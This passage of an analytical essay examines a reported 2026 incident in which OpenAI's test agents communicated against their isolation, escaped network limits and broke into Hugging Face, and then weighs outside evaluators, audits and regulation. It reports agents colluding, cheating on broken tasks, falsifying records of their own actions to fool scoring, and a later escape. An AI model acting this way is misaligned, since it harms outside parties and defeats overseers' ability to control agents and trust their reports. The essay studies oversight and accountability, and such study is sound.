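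Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although each was supposed to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack without any person telling them to.

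The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents quickly found a way to cheat that would have worked. But a published description of the test mentioned a second check on how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for information about that check. OpenAI had never included the second check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted that the attack was wrong and declined to take part.

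Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also broken into real systems during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models and held back its largest planned training run.

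On September 20, after OpenAI had resumed training, an agent in a training run again got past the limits on its network access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

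### Early rocket failures or signs of drift?

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". In some ways it resembles the early Atlas failures, which taught engineers a good deal without doing intolerable damage. No injuries have been reported. Investigators could read the agents' messages and much of their reasoning, far more than engineers can recover from most exploded rockets. They also found causes that developers can work on. For example, OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and few agents gave up when a task was impossible. OpenAI now trains its models to stop and report a broken task.

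The events before the attack look more like drift. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, and the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity disabled a shared service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were communicating again. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the team's observations in May were, much as NASA's senior managers heard only short summaries about the O-rings.

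OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it during these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Leaving protections switched off is a well-known cause of disasters, including the one at Bhopal.

OpenAI missed signals for six weeks, far less than the 22 years in which NASA got used to falling foam, and its later behavior is better evidence of whether it is drifting. In June, a test continued despite an alarm about many agents, but in September OpenAI stopped much of its work after one agent escaped. Under its new rule for the most severe alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, something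 Thiokol's managers failed to do the night before Challenger's launch. But the rule has been in force for only a few months, and drift usually sets in after a long period without accidents.

AI failures may also become harder to study as the systems improve. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the automatic scoring, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Engineers inspecting an O-ring for erosion don't have to worry about deliberate concealment by the part. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that this might be the last clear warning, because later agents could be better at covering their tracks. She also says the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover by AI. That is a personal impression that nobody can measure, but the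 falsified records are good evidence for her worry that later warnings could be less clear.

The attack also counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expected systems to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gave them access to important ones, but these agents took access that nobody had given them, before their main model had any customers. Slow adoption by businesses offers little protection against an accident inside the developer's laboratory. The attack is consistent with their claim that the main defenses should be outside the AI system, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

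### Inspectors who need an invitation

OpenAI decided which dates the outside investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators' remit did not include OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that when making some drafting and redaction decisions they considered the risk that companies would stop inviting investigators, which an official inspector would not have to worry about.

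Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger arrangement on September 12. He called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, starting with outside evaluators working inside each company. On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

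Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the team's size as six and says Anthropic cannot veto its findings. The best comparison is with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

| | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | METR at Anthropic | METR's investigation at OpenAI |
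|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | Congress | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What can it see? | Licensed plants and their safety records | Most of what Anthropic's own risk staff see, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Records of the attack, mostly from one week |
| What can it publish? | Inspection reports, without security details or trade secrets | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public | Its findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
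| Can it stop the work? | Yes | No | No |

The last row is the most important. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. There had been no meltdown, but the plant stayed shut for about two years. If METR found a comparable lapse at Anthropic, it could tell the public, but the company would decide what to do next.

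Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. His company sells security services, but he is probably right about the workload. But the team's lack of power is a bigger problem than its size. The NRC has usually stationed only two or three resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and they can be effective because they have legal authority and the support of specialists.

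Evaluators inside a company can at least see problems early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a model just before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do such work itself, but the dates support it.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. A company can weaken a voluntary commitment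 in this way without breaking any rule.

Laws do not yet provide enough oversight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but legislators removed an audit requirement before passing it. The European Union's AI Office has had stronger powers, the closest to a nuclear regulator's, since August 2026. It can demand documents, test the most capable models, fine their developers and have a model withdrawn from the market. But the EU law mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only.

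*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits. The best current practice reaches only the first level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The paper also proposes preventing companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and creating a body to supervise auditors. These steps could come before the harder technical problems are solved. A government would still have to provide the power to stop dangerous work, and it would need expert staff, whom the NRC itself is now losing.

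### Who carries the risk, and what limits would cost

Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test. An astronaut can refuse a flight, but a company or a hospital cannot refuse to share the internet with other people's AI agents. If Yudkowsky and Soares are even partly right, the people at risk include billions who have never used an AI product. Many of them might benefit from AI, through better medicine for example, but much of the profit will go to the developers' owners, who have not asked anyone else to accept the danger.

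On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Soares calls for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the drawbacks of such restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Limits on nuclear weapons have required decades of diplomacy and inspections, and were enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to make. The methods for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To enforce a ban, governments might have to control what researchers publish and which models people can download. Restrictions would also keep useful tools from defenders, who can use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, for example by better securing hospitals and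 power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Resilience is worth paying for in any case, because it also helps against human attackers. But its proponents may underestimate how far governments could slow the most advanced AI work. The largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Controls on those chips would do little about abilities that have already spread, but they could delay new ones.

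The value of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk. If advanced AI would bring steady benefits for a century, a year's delay would lose about 1% of them. A 1% chance of an irreversible disaster at the start would lose the same share on average, and would also put everything else that people value at risk. A year's delay that made such a disaster even one percentage point less likely would therefore be worthwhile. It would be a bad choice if a less careful developer used the year to catch up, and it would harm anyone who died of a disease that AI could have helped to cure that year.

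Limits on how companies test their models cost far less than a ban or a year's delay. The monitoring that could have warned OpenAI in July already existed, and running it would have required mainly computing time. Under the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, an operator that omits a precaution requiring so little has not made its system acceptably safe. A regulator could conclude this without first estimating the probability of a catastrophe.
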